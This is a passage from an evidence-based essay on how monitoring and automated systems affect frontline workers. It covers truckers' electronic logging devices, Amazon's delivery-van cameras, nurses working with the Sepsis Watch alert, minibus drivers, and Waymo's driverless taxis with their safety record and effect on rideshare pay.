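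The three researchers gave some of the underlying counts in *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an MH&L News article on an earlier version of the study. Before the rule, inspectors found an intentional hours violation in 10.6 per cent of inspections of independent owner-operators. The figure fell to 8.0 per cent once the rule took effect, and to 6.0 per cent when strict enforcement began in April 2018. Meanwhile, the same drivers' unsafe-driving violations rose from 248 to 356 a week, and their crashes rose by 11.6 per cent.

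The finding that crashes did not fall is stronger than the suggestion that they rose. The researchers had no mileage data for small carriers, so they used freight spending and company registrations to adjust for a busier year. If small carriers drove more in 2018 than those figures imply, they could have had more crashes without driving any less safely. The crash counts also include collisions that other people caused, which truckers' logging devices will not prevent. The National Academies attribute more than half of multi-vehicle crashes involving tractor-trailers to the other drivers.

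National death figures can't show whether the devices reduced deaths, although critics of the rule often cite them. Deaths in truck crashes reached a 30-year high after the mandate, but the agency had forecast only 26 fewer deaths a year, in a country that had 3,608 fatal truck crashes in 2011. Ordinary year-to-year variation would hide an effect that small. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that the government cannot confirm any improvement.

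### Evidence on the other side

Steve Bryan, the head of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding on speeding but not the one on crashes. He told the trade magazine CCJ that speeding violations across the industry had fallen dramatically between the eight months before April 2018 and the eight months after. He said this was because firms often buy logging devices as part of a larger system that also reports each truck's speed to the office, and drivers slow down when the office can see how fast they are going.

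Both findings could be right. An owner-operator with one truck has no office to worry about, so the effect Bryan describes would mostly occur in larger fleets. Suppose small carriers commit 250 speeding violations a week and everyone else commits 750. If violations rise 26 per cent among small carriers, to 315, and fall 30 per cent among the rest, to 525, the industry total still drops from 1,000 to 840.

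Carrier size is probably not the whole explanation, because Overdrive's *Study* found that unsafe-driving violations rose at least slightly among carriers of every size. The comparisons also differ in what they counted and when. Bryan counted only speeding, and his "before" period included more than three months in which the devices were already compulsory. He also compared different seasons, whereas Scott's team compared the same months in 2017 and 2018. Splitting Vigillo's figures by carrier size, for matching months, would do much to settle the question.

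The main study supporting the devices is the 2014 FMCSA report by Jeffrey Hickman and colleagues at Virginia Tech. They compared trucks with and without electronic recorders at 11 carriers, most of them large, across 15.6 billion miles driven between 2008 and 2012. Trucks with recorders had 12 per cent fewer crashes. The table compares this study with the later one.

| | Hickman and colleagues | Scott and colleagues |
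|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 11, mostly large | Small ones, with eight large ones as controls |
| Hours violations | About half as many | 43% fewer (single-truck carriers) |
| All crashes, including minor ones | 12% fewer | Not counted |
| Crashes serious enough for federal records | 1% fewer (not significant) | No fall |

The two studies conflict much less than their headlines suggest. Both measured serious crashes, and neither found a clear improvement. Hickman and colleagues attribute their null result to a shortage of data, but they had nearly 9,000 serious crashes, and their confidence interval, from an 8 per cent reduction to a 6 per cent increase, is narrow enough to make a 12 per cent reduction unlikely. They had fewer than 1,000 crashes in which fatigue might have played a part, and the interval for those, from a 20 per cent reduction to a 22 per cent increase, is too wide to show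 whether the devices made a difference. Fatigue crashes are the kind the devices are supposed to prevent, as the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association pointed out in Heavy Duty Trucking's *OOIDA Refutes Recent Electronic Logging Device Study* (2014).

Results also varied widely between carriers around the 12 per cent average. At one, trucks with recorders crashed about a third less often per mile than trucks without them, and at another they crashed 80 per cent more often. A third carrier's crash rate fell by almost half after it installed the recorders, but it was also starting to use predictive models to manage risk, so how a firm uses the data may matter more than the device.

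Some in the industry reply that critics are judging the rule by the wrong standard. *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety*, written by Heller and Sanner for an association of truckload carriers, rejects the idea that the devices' overarching goal was to reduce crashes. This is a reasonable view of what the devices can do. But the agency justified the rule to the public by forecasting that it would reduce crashes and deaths, and compliance with the hours limits matters only if it makes someone safer.

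### What drivers objected to

Karen Levy, a sociologist and lawyer at Cornell University, started interviewing truck drivers at truck stops in 2011. Her book *Data Driven* also draws on visits to trade shows, law offices and truck-stop bars. Fieldwork like this is good at showing what the complaints are about, but not how common each one is.

Privacy was one concern, because long-haul drivers live in their cabs for days or weeks and a device that monitors their work also monitors them at home. In Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers* (2023), Levy says that drivers kept telling her the device treated them like a criminal or a child.

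The rule requires little more than a record of hours, but few firms buy a device that records only that. Levy, in *Labor Under Many Eyes*, compares the rule to an order that every worker carry a phone that can make calls, which in practice would mean a smartphone. Since firms must buy the hardware anyway, they can add software that tracks speed, fuel use and departures from the recommended route, and cameras that monitor a driver's eyelids for signs of sleep. Insurers and other companies also want the data.

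Drivers also objected to losing the freedom to use their own judgement. Levy observed that a dispatcher with the driver's hours on one screen and the weather forecast on another could overrule a driver who thought the road too dangerous. The log shows the dispatcher how much legal driving time is left, so the dispatcher can use a limit meant to make drivers stop as a reason to keep them driving. In one industry survey, which Levy acknowledges was not representative, 78 per cent of drivers said that since the rule they had felt more pressure to drive when they thought it better to stop.

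FMCSA anticipated some of this, because a court had struck down an earlier version of the rule in 2011 for failing to deal with harassment. The final rule forbids carriers from using the device to push drivers into breaking the hours limits or driving while ill or fatigued. It also requires a mute function so that messages don't wake a driver in the sleeper berth. But the rule's definition of harassment doesn't seem to cover a dispatcher who sends a driver into a snowstorm when the driver is rested and has hours left under the limit.

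The third complaint was that the rule did not address pay. According to Levy, truckers' pay has fallen by more than half since the government deregulated the industry around 1980, and federal overtime law does not cover them. She argues in Phenomenal World's *Cyborg Trucking* (2022) that firms want their drivers to comply but also want freight to move quickly, and sometimes encourage drivers to break the rules. She thinks an economic problem needs an economic solution, and that the devices might be useful alongside one. She does not want to bring back paper logs.

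BGSU's *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads* describes a study of more than 40,000 carriers in which those that paid drivers more had fewer crashes. The link was weaker when jobs were scarce or carriers' costs were rising, so higher pay may not improve safety equally everywhere. Better-paying firms may also attract more careful drivers. Levinson objects to Levy's call for more truck parking, arguing that trucks already pay less in fuel tax than the cost of the damage they do to roads, and that taxpayers would be covering another of the industry's costs.

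Levy notes that larger firms supported the mandate partly because it gave them an advantage over smaller rivals. Those firms can fairly reply that companies that obeyed the limits had been competing with others that falsified their logs. According to Overdrive, regulators have since made the break rules more flexible and given drivers some ways to pause the 14-hour clock. A pause helps a driver stuck at a dock finish the route without speeding, though the wait is still unpaid.

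### Cameras in delivery vans

If measuring drivers' hours pushes them to speed, one response is to measure their speed too. When the first results of the Scott study came out, the owner-operators' association worried that safety campaigners would use them to demand speed limiters, according to Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals*. Amazon has gone much further in monitoring its delivery van drivers.

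In early 2021 Amazon began installing a camera system called Driveri, developed by Netradyne. *Eyes on Drivers*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a system with one set of cameras facing the road, another facing the driver, and motion sensors that detect braking and turning. Software looks for 16 kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as reading a text message or ignoring a stop sign. When it detects one, it warns the driver aloud and uploads a video to Amazon.

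These events feed into each driver's weekly rating of "poor", "fair", "good" or "fantastic". Most of the drivers work for small contractors, and a contractor gets a bonus only if its drivers' combined scores reach "fantastic", according to Entrepreneur. One contractor in Washington complained that Amazon was really using the cameras to avoid paying delivery companies. Drivers who refuse to consent to the cameras may lose their jobs, according to *Designing Fair AI in Human Resource Management* by Park, Ahn and colleagues.

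Amazon argues that an immediate warning can prevent a crash, which a weekly review cannot. The company reported that accidents and sign violations had both fallen since it introduced the cameras. The fall in accidents matters more, because the camera counts the violations, and that count will fall if drivers become safer but also if they merely learn what triggers it. HotHardware's *Why Are Amazon's AI Camera Overlords Punishing Good Delivery Drivers?* reports that some drivers now stop twice at a stop sign, once where the camera will register it and again where they can see round the corner. Without a comparison group, even a real fall in accidents might have causes other than the cameras.

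Many of the complaints are about false positives. In Vice's *Amazon’s AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn’t Make* (2021), a Los Angeles driver said that whenever another car cut in, the camera issued a warning to keep a safe distance, and the event counted towards the score that determined his bonus. Another driver said the camera flagged a stop sign on a dirt road where there wasn't one.

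Because most driving is safe, even a small error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose a driver passes 500 stop signs in a week and runs two of them. The camera catches both but also wrongly flags one in every hundred proper stops. The driver's record for the week will show two correct flags and about five wrong ones, while a driver who ran no signs would still get about five flags, all of them wrong.

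Other complaints concern what Amazon chose to count. In Fortune's *Amazon delivery driver breaks down AI surveillance in vans* (2023), a driver said that the system counted sipping coffee at the wheel, which is legal, and touching the console to connect a phone as distraction. It also counted how often she buckled her seatbelt and recorded a violation if the number was too low. A more accurate camera would not resolve her complaint about the coffee, because it would flag the sipping more reliably. All of these are individual accounts, so they can't show how often the system is wrong. Amazon and Netradyne have the videos and could publish an error rate.

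The best recent evidence concerns technology that helps drivers rather than grading them. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) found that driver-assistance systems reduce a motorist's risk of any accident by 11 to 14 per cent, and of a fatal single-vehicle accident by about a third. The study covers motorists in general, so it doesn't show that Amazon's cameras work, but it makes the case for real-time help more credible. Logging devices can also provide such help. Since December 2022, Virginia's transport department has used them to warn truckers about congestion and weather restrictions (VTRC, *Evaluation of A Truck In-Cab Alert System*, 2025).

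Amazon could therefore keep the spoken warnings and drop the weekly score. The company might answer that drivers ignore warnings if there is no penalty for doing so. It could test this by using only the warnings at some depots and both the warnings and the score at others, then comparing accident rates.

### Resisting safety, or resisting its cost

Drivers' objections to these devices should weaken when someone else pays if they were resisting the cost, but not if they were resisting safety itself.

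In the trucking example, the driver who kept to 54 mph lost $64.80 because of a five-hour wait. If the shipper paid $13 an hour for the wait, that would cover the loss, and the driver would have no financial reason to speed. The load would still be 108 miles short at the end of the day, so the customer would have to accept a delay. Under the present arrangement, the driver either loses the pay or speeds to recover it, which puts other motorists at greater risk.

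Amazon uses a different arrangement for long-distance freight. On a page for carriers hired through its Relay service, it offers bonuses for miles without a collision if they install approved dash cams. It promises to combine the data across each carrier's drivers, and not to use the data to manage individuals or let it affect the carrier's performance score. One carrier's owner gave half of each quarter's bonus to the drivers with the best safety scores. The page is promotional, and that owner was evidently still scoring his drivers, but the arrangement shows that a company can pay for safety without reducing a driver's bonus each time another car cuts in.

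Much of the resistance does seem to be about money. Van drivers complain that they lose money because of other people's driving, and truckers complain about unpaid hours at the dock. Levy says drivers break the hours rules because they have to make a living. That explains the falsified logs but doesn't excuse them, because a family in the next lane never agreed to share the road with someone 16 hours into a shift.

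Paying truckers in full for every hour at the dock would not resolve the objection about privacy, because they would still sleep in a monitored cab. Levy suggests separating the technologies, so that the device the government requires can't double as the employer's. Regulators discussed such a limit but did not adopt it, and few long-haul drivers belong to a union that could bargain for one. But if Bryan is right that drivers in the larger fleets slowed down because the office could see their speed, separation would remove the surveillance that slowed them.

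## Extra work and blame for frontline staff

Automated systems can create work for frontline staff that leaves no record and that the designers often have not planned for. Somebody has to get a doctor to act on a risk score before it can help a patient, and drivers have to deal with complaints from passengers who dislike a route that a computer chose. These burdens are harder to see than a bonus that a van driver loses because of a camera, which shows up in the week's pay.

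### The telephone calls behind Sepsis Watch

Sepsis is an abnormal reaction to infection that can make organs fail. It is the leading cause of death among inpatients in the United States. Early treatment helps, but even specialists often disagree about who has sepsis. In November 2018 Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning model built at Duke, to find likely cases in its emergency department.

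An earlier alert at Duke had failed. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that it appeared in the electronic record more than 100 times a day for certain high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86 per cent of the messages. Sendak's team, which developed Sepsis Watch, wanted to spare the doctors, so it sent the Sepsis Watch alerts to the rapid response nurses, who monitor patients around the hospital and help with those who need extra care.

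Every hour the model estimates each patient's chance of developing sepsis within four hours. Patients who score above 60 per cent appear in red on a nurse's iPad, and those who already meet the criteria for sepsis appear in black. The nurse, who works in another part of the hospital, calls the emergency doctor in charge of the patient. Only the doctor can diagnose sepsis and start treatment. If the doctor does so, the nurse checks that staff complete a set of recommended steps, known as the bundle. At the red threshold, about one flag in five was correct.

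Officially, the nurse's job is to watch a screen and make calls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish spent two years studying what the job involved in practice. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins argue that a new system breaks existing working relationships, and that somebody has to repair them before the system is useful. They call this "repair work", and at Duke the nurses did most of it.

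When a hospital's AI model flagged a patient, nurses phoned senior doctors to suggest a diagnosis, which nurses do not usually do. They had rarely met the doctors they were calling. *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023) quotes one nurse who remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?" Doctors asked why the model had flagged a patient who looked stable. Dina Sarro, who helped to lead the nursing team, says in WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she had no good answer because the software gave no reasons. One nurse wrongly came to believe that it searched the records for keywords. Some doctors worried that a patient might sue them if they ignored a warning that turned out to be right.

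Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven doctors about how they coped. The nurses read a patient's chart before calling so they could discuss the case and show they had prepared. They avoided calling during shift changes, asked how the doctor was before bringing up the patient, and grouped patients from the same part of the department into one call. If the doctor disagreed with the alert, the nurses did not argue.

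Sendak and colleagues acknowledge that the designers had not foreseen the chart reviews. The designers had also given explanations of the score a low priority, because the recommended treatment is the same whatever caused the sepsis. But doctors still wanted a reason to believe that a particular patient had sepsis, and nurses had to find one in the chart. By 2020, Sandhu and colleagues described the chart review as a standard part of the procedure, so the hospital did eventually recognise some of this work.

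The work could take up a good part of a shift. During the pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and another seven were at high risk, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review. If each chart took ten minutes to read, all 21 would take three and a half hours, not including any calls.

The nurses' tact could also delay patients' care. At Duke, sepsis set in about two hours after admission on average, so a nurse who waits for a good moment to call may lose much of the benefit of an early warning. Sandhu and colleagues found that nurses sometimes waited for more test results before they felt confident enough to call. Hao reports that the nurses decided to make just one call a day about several patients, but this is unlikely to have been their usual practice because sepsis develops so fast.

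Doctors also had complaints. One said that whenever they ordered blood cultures, they got a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later about an infection they were already looking into.

### Do sepsis alerts help patients?

At Duke, staff completed the whole bundle for 28 per cent of sepsis patients before the launch and 63 per cent in the first months afterwards, according to Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis*. These figures measure whether staff followed the recommended steps, which is easier to improve than survival. It is also unclear how much the model contributed to the increase. Royer (2020), in a summary of *Repairing Innovation*, notes that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses' calls had helped simply by reminding doctors about sepsis.

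*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024), a later study of a similar alert, also suggests that the benefit may depend partly on nurses. Sepsis deaths in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced the alert. Nurses reported telling a doctor or other provider in about 55 per cent of cases, and in those cases patients got antibiotics sooner. The study compared results before and after the launch, so something else may have caused the fall in deaths.

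Evidence from randomised trials is less certain. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined trials of systems that monitor patients for sepsis and other kinds of deterioration. For alerts based on predictive models, the odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, but the plausible range was 0.61 to 2.31, so the alerts might substantially reduce or increase deaths.

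The strongest single result comes from a much simpler alert, which applies a fixed rule to a few vital signs. In a trial with 60,055 ward patients in five hospitals, the alert reduced the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days by 15 per cent, according to *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*, a news report from December 2024. Yin and colleagues' main analysis of deaths covers fewer than 14,000 observations, so it evidently leaves this trial out.

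There is better evidence that alerts speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that a machine-learning alert in a Thai hospital raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60 to 68 per cent. But *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) warns that false alarms use up staff attention and can lead doctors to give antibiotics to people who don't need them.

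Nurses elsewhere have been less content than those at Duke. Scientific American describes nurses who had to deal with the consequences when a flawed product became policy. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) argues that clinical AI often raises the risk of burnout when hospitals add it without redesigning the work around it.

### Apologising for the computer's route

Nurses at Duke could prepare for difficult conversations, but drivers for Shucle, a South Korean minibus service run by Hyundai, have to handle them while driving. Shucle pools passengers going in roughly the same direction, and its software keeps changing the route as new requests come in.

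Suppose a passenger is ten minutes from home when the software adds a pick-up. The detour delays her by six minutes and saves the new passenger a 20-minute wait for the next vehicle. That is a net gain of 14 minutes, so the software is doing what its operator wants. But the delayed passenger is already in the vehicle and can complain to the driver, while the one who benefits is not on board yet.

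For *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 Shucle drivers for 40 to 60 minutes each and sorted their accounts into recurring kinds of work. The paper appeared in October 2026, but the interviews took place 18 to 22 months after the service launched in 2021, so the drivers were describing conditions in 2022 or 2023. The researchers had no ties to the company. Their evidence is limited to what drivers said about their own work, because they did not ride along or interview passengers.

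Drivers' extra work starts before anyone complains. One driver watches the passenger's face in the mirror as soon as a detour appears on the screen. Another said that when the arrival time slips and the passenger starts huffing, "I apologize like I'm the one who's late." That driver feared that the passenger would otherwise delete the app. When passengers ask why the route has changed, drivers have little training in how the software decides, so they work out a plausible explanation from what they can see, such as a new passenger joining. Some bend the rules by taking a shortcut or letting people off near their stop, and one admitted to speeding to make up for delays.

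When a driver succeeds in placating a passenger, the company's records don't show the effort. A passenger who accepts an apology for a detour doesn't file a complaint, so the company never learns that the detour annoyed anyone. But if the driver takes a short cut to calm a passenger down, the log may show that the driver left the route, but not why.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it goes wrong. The name comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the person takes the blame, the system and the organisation behind it look better than they should.

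A Shucle driver whose passenger arrives late fits this description fairly well. The software chose the detour, but the passenger blames the driver, whose apology protects the service's reputation. Passengers' ratings count towards drivers' evaluations, so the blame can have consequences for the driver. The stakes are modest, though, and Sohn and colleagues do not report that the company punished anyone for a late arrival.

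The driver who sped is a harder case because speeding was the driver's own choice and endangered people who had nothing to do with the delay. If it had led to a crash, the driver would have deserved part of the blame. But investigators who looked only at the vehicle's speed would miss the delays that had built up on a schedule the driver did not set. The term is useful here if it leads them to also examine the schedule, but it should not excuse the speeding.

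It fits Duke's doctors less well, even though some feared lawsuits, because they had full authority to accept or reject a warning. A doctor who has good reason to reject one can also record the reason.

### What staff need depends on who decides

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. They found that workers in all three fields wanted explanations and control, but for purposes that varied with how much authority the system had.

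| The system's role | Who decides | What staff need |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, such as software that marks possible problems on a scan | The worker | Warnings about when the software may be unreliable |
| Arbiter, such as software that approves or refuses loans | The system | Reasons they can pass on to the customer, and a way to add facts it missed |
| Manager, such as software that assigns shifts | The system, unless a worker can justify departing from it | A view of its patterns over time, and someone to raise them with |

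A radiologist, for instance, wanted the software to warn when a scan's quality might limit its performance. One of the loan officers described two friends in very similar circumstances, one of whom got a loan while the other did not. The officer could only apologize to the friend who was refused. Others saw the software reject people whose bankruptcies had followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster, and had little ability to add that information to the system. Lee and colleagues call this an asymmetry between accountability and authority, meaning that the worker has to answer for a decision that the system made.

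In workplaces where software acted as a manager, people had to justify departing from its decisions but not following them. Workers at one restaurant chain wondered why the same colleague always got the same station, which they could not have learned from an explanation of a single shift.

One weakness of the study is that every assistant was in healthcare and every arbiter in finance, so the differences might come from the industries and not from the systems' authority. Sepsis Watch suggests that authority does matter. It was a healthcare system that officially only assisted, yet the nurses, much like the loan officers, had to justify a score they had not produced to someone who wanted reasons, and they needed an explanation they could pass on.

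### When discretion undoes a public choice

Giving staff more power to overrule a system would ease many of these problems, but it would also let them overrule the people who chose the system's aims. Suppose a city council votes to reserve half of its job-training places for people who have been out of work for more than a year. Caseworkers who think others would make better use of the places could make enough exceptions to undo the policy without a vote.

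Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, tested how much power a limited overseer has. No people took part. The researchers used 506 records from an old dataset on housing in Boston as a stand-in for cases, and trained a model to classify them while keeping two kinds of unfairness low:

model's objective = fit to the data − (w₁ × first unfairness) − (w₂ × second unfairness)

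The researchers set the weights w₁ and w₂, which represent the policymaker's values, at 0.5 and 0.25. The overseer was a second model with different weights. The researchers then looked for all the pairs of weights that would have led to the same decisions in at least 99 per cent of cases, and found a wide range. They conclude that an overseer who changes only 1 per cent of decisions can make it unclear which values the system serves.

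That is true, but the result is also partly reassuring. If very different weights lead to the same decision in 99 cases out of 100, the choice between them made little difference to most cases in this dataset.

In the job-training example, suppose 1,000 people apply for 200 places, with 100 reserved for the long-term unemployed. Moving a place from one applicant to another changes two decisions, so caseworkers who may change 1 per cent of decisions can make five swaps. If every swap goes against the long-term unemployed, their share of the places falls from 50 per cent to 47.5 per cent. With a limit of 10 per cent, caseworkers can make 50 such swaps, and the share falls to 25 per cent. Swaps in both directions would largely cancel out, so whether staff consistently favour one group matters more than how many decisions they override.

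Another experiment is more worrying because it involved a well-meaning overseer. The overseer corrected some of the model's decisions to match recorded outcomes, as an experienced caseworker might. Each correction made the decisions more accurate by the standard of past outcomes, but the unfairness tended to grow because those outcomes were biased. In the same way, caseworkers who judge every case well by past experience could defeat a policy meant to change a historical pattern.

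Discretion can also serve a public aim, as it seems to have done when Allegheny's call screeners overrode high scores. An emergency dispatcher who knows that an alert is wrong should be free to ignore it. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest telling staff which aims the policy serves and showing them running totals of everyone's decisions. Caseworkers in the job-training example would then see the share of places for the long-term unemployed falling while they could still correct it.

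### The operators' case

Operators can reply that extra work for some staff may mean less work overall. Duke's old alert interrupted everyone, mostly unnecessarily. Under Sepsis Watch, a small team filtered the alerts and became good at it. Several nurses were proud of the new role, and one preferred it to turning, lifting and cleaning patients. Doctors disliked the calls but found them less tiring than pop-ups. This evidence is favourable partly because four of the 15 interviewees had helped to develop the programme. But after the interviews, Duke stopped requiring a call if the doctor had already ruled out sepsis or started treating it, which shows that an operator can reduce the extra work once it knows about it.

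The hospital at Duke could have timed nurses and doctors before and after the launch to find out whether the total burden fell. Even a lower total would leave open who should do the work, and for what pay. Walker (2024), in a presentation on a US government health site, treats this as a matter of equity, because employers often undervalue repair work and fail to plan for it.

Operators also argue that someone must remain answerable. A patient whose infection went untreated, or a customer whose loan application failed, needs a person to turn to. Taking staff out of the process would spare them the blame but leave the patient or customer with nobody to ask. This is a strong argument for keeping staff involved, and also for giving them the authority to act on complaints, so that a loan officer, for example, can reopen a case rather than only apologise.

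Hospitals could prepare for the extra work before they switch a system on. Kshatri recommends deciding who will receive each alert, what that person should do, and how heavy the burden may get before the hospital pauses the system. Shucle could show passengers the reason for a detour on a screen, so that drivers wouldn't have to guess.

Sohn and colleagues warn against making this work visible by turning it into another performance measure. A device meant to record truckers' hours has already become a way to monitor much else. A hospital would learn enough to set staffing levels by timing a sample of calls for two weeks, without recording the nurses' names.

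## Saving lives at the cost of livelihoods: driverless taxis

Shucle's drivers have to apologise for the computer's route, but they still have jobs. Driverless taxis need no drivers, and most of the people who stand to lose income from them drive for Uber and Lyft. The main argument for driverless taxis is that they injure far fewer people.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, develops and operates the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) and operates in 15 American cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Nobody sits behind the wheel, but remote staff can help a car that gets into difficulty.

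### Where the 82 per cent comes from

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 crashes that injured someone per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with the company's estimate of 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82 per cent lower, or 841 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95 per cent lower, or 55 fewer. Deaths alone would be too rare to compare, because at the national rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three over this distance.

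The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, in which Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied it to the first 56.7 million miles. For Waymo, they count crashes that it must by law report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. For human drivers, they divide the number of vehicles in police crash records by the state's estimate of miles driven. They include only passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways.

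Waymo then makes two adjustments. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense areas. It also raises the human rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without the second adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

Nearly half of the avoided injury crashes were collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 15 such collisions, and human drivers would have had 404. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end collisions, where Waymo's cars had 88 and human drivers would have had 169, presumably because even a carefully driven car can be hit from behind.

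Outsiders have found large reductions too. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, or 68 per cent fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). It counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for people driving the newest cars. Insurers pay such claims only when their customer is liable, so other people's mistakes do not explain Waymo's advantage.

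The results for individual cities are less settled. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the Institute's reductions as 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 in Los Angeles and only 35 in San Francisco. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars crashed more often than human drivers did in Austin, but the service there opened to the public only in 2025, so that result is probably based on few miles. In Waymo's own analysis, San Francisco is the best city, with 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two analyses cover different years and different kinds of crash, so both could be right. But the San Francisco area accounts for about 59 per cent of Waymo's 841 avoided crashes, from 30 per cent of its miles. If the true human rate there were half of Waymo's estimate,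 the 841 would fall to about 565, although the overall reduction would still be roughly three-quarters.

The jobs at stake belong to professional drivers, but Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including drunk people and teenagers. Professional drivers may be safer than that average, and Waymo says no public data exist to check. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) did compare Waymo with human Uber drivers in San Francisco and found that Waymo crashed less, but the comparison covered only about a million driverless miles.

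### Risks that do not show up as crashes

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame. Another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department called this an "imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed out that construction workers are present in such closures. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. Nobody was hurt, and the company says there were no collisions.

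The ban is consistent with the safety record, because Waymo's 82 per cent figure covers only surface streets and counts only crashes. It does not include cases where a car drives through a closure without hitting anyone, even though that exposes any worker in the closed lane to a risk that a barrier was supposed to remove.

Waymo had also had a chance to fix the fault. After its cars entered construction zones in May, it stopped freeway rides until late July. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the earlier incidents partly to software that prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards too highly, and partly to a failure to recognise the zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. The new recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars,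 and at the end of November the only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

In December 2025 Waymo also recalled its software because its cars would sometimes stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is now asking whether the fix worked, since most of the violations happened after Waymo installed it. NHTSA and federal crash investigators are also examining a January collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

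Driverless taxis can delay ambulances. A Waymo car blocked one for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), and such delays rarely appear in the data that companies must report. California has since tightened its rules, requiring companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and letting officials order a fleet to clear an area within two minutes, as described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. More driverless cars could also mean more congestion and longer waits, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026).

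Disabled people could both gain and lose from driverless taxis. In September 2025 the US Justice Department sued Uber, alleging that its drivers routinely refused people with service dogs or folding wheelchairs, which Uber disputes. Driverless taxis would prevent refusals by drivers, but there would be no driver to help a passenger find the door or stow a wheelchair. Someone who has to travel in a wheelchair also needs an adapted vehicle and often a person to secure the wheelchair.

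### What drivers have lost so far

The evidence on drivers' pay has changed as robotaxi fleets have grown. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* found that hourly pay fell between July 2024 and July 2025 in all four robotaxi cities it examined. The drop ranged from 3.8 per cent in Phoenix to 6.9 per cent in San Francisco, while hourly pay nationally rose by 1 per cent. A driver earning $25 an hour and working 2,000 hours a year would make between $2,400 and $3,950 less a year than if their pay had followed the national trend.

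Gridwise Analytics (2026), a firm that tracks drivers' earnings, found that drivers' trips per hour also fell by 5.3 per cent in five robotaxi cities, compared with 2.6 per cent nationwide.

But a later Gridwise report, *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, finds that San Francisco's drivers earned 16 per cent more per quarter in spring 2026 than in spring 2024. The median price for passengers stayed at $16.95, while the platforms' median fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip. Uber and Lyft may be giving up part of their share to keep drivers from leaving, although Gridwise warns that it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other factors in a city.

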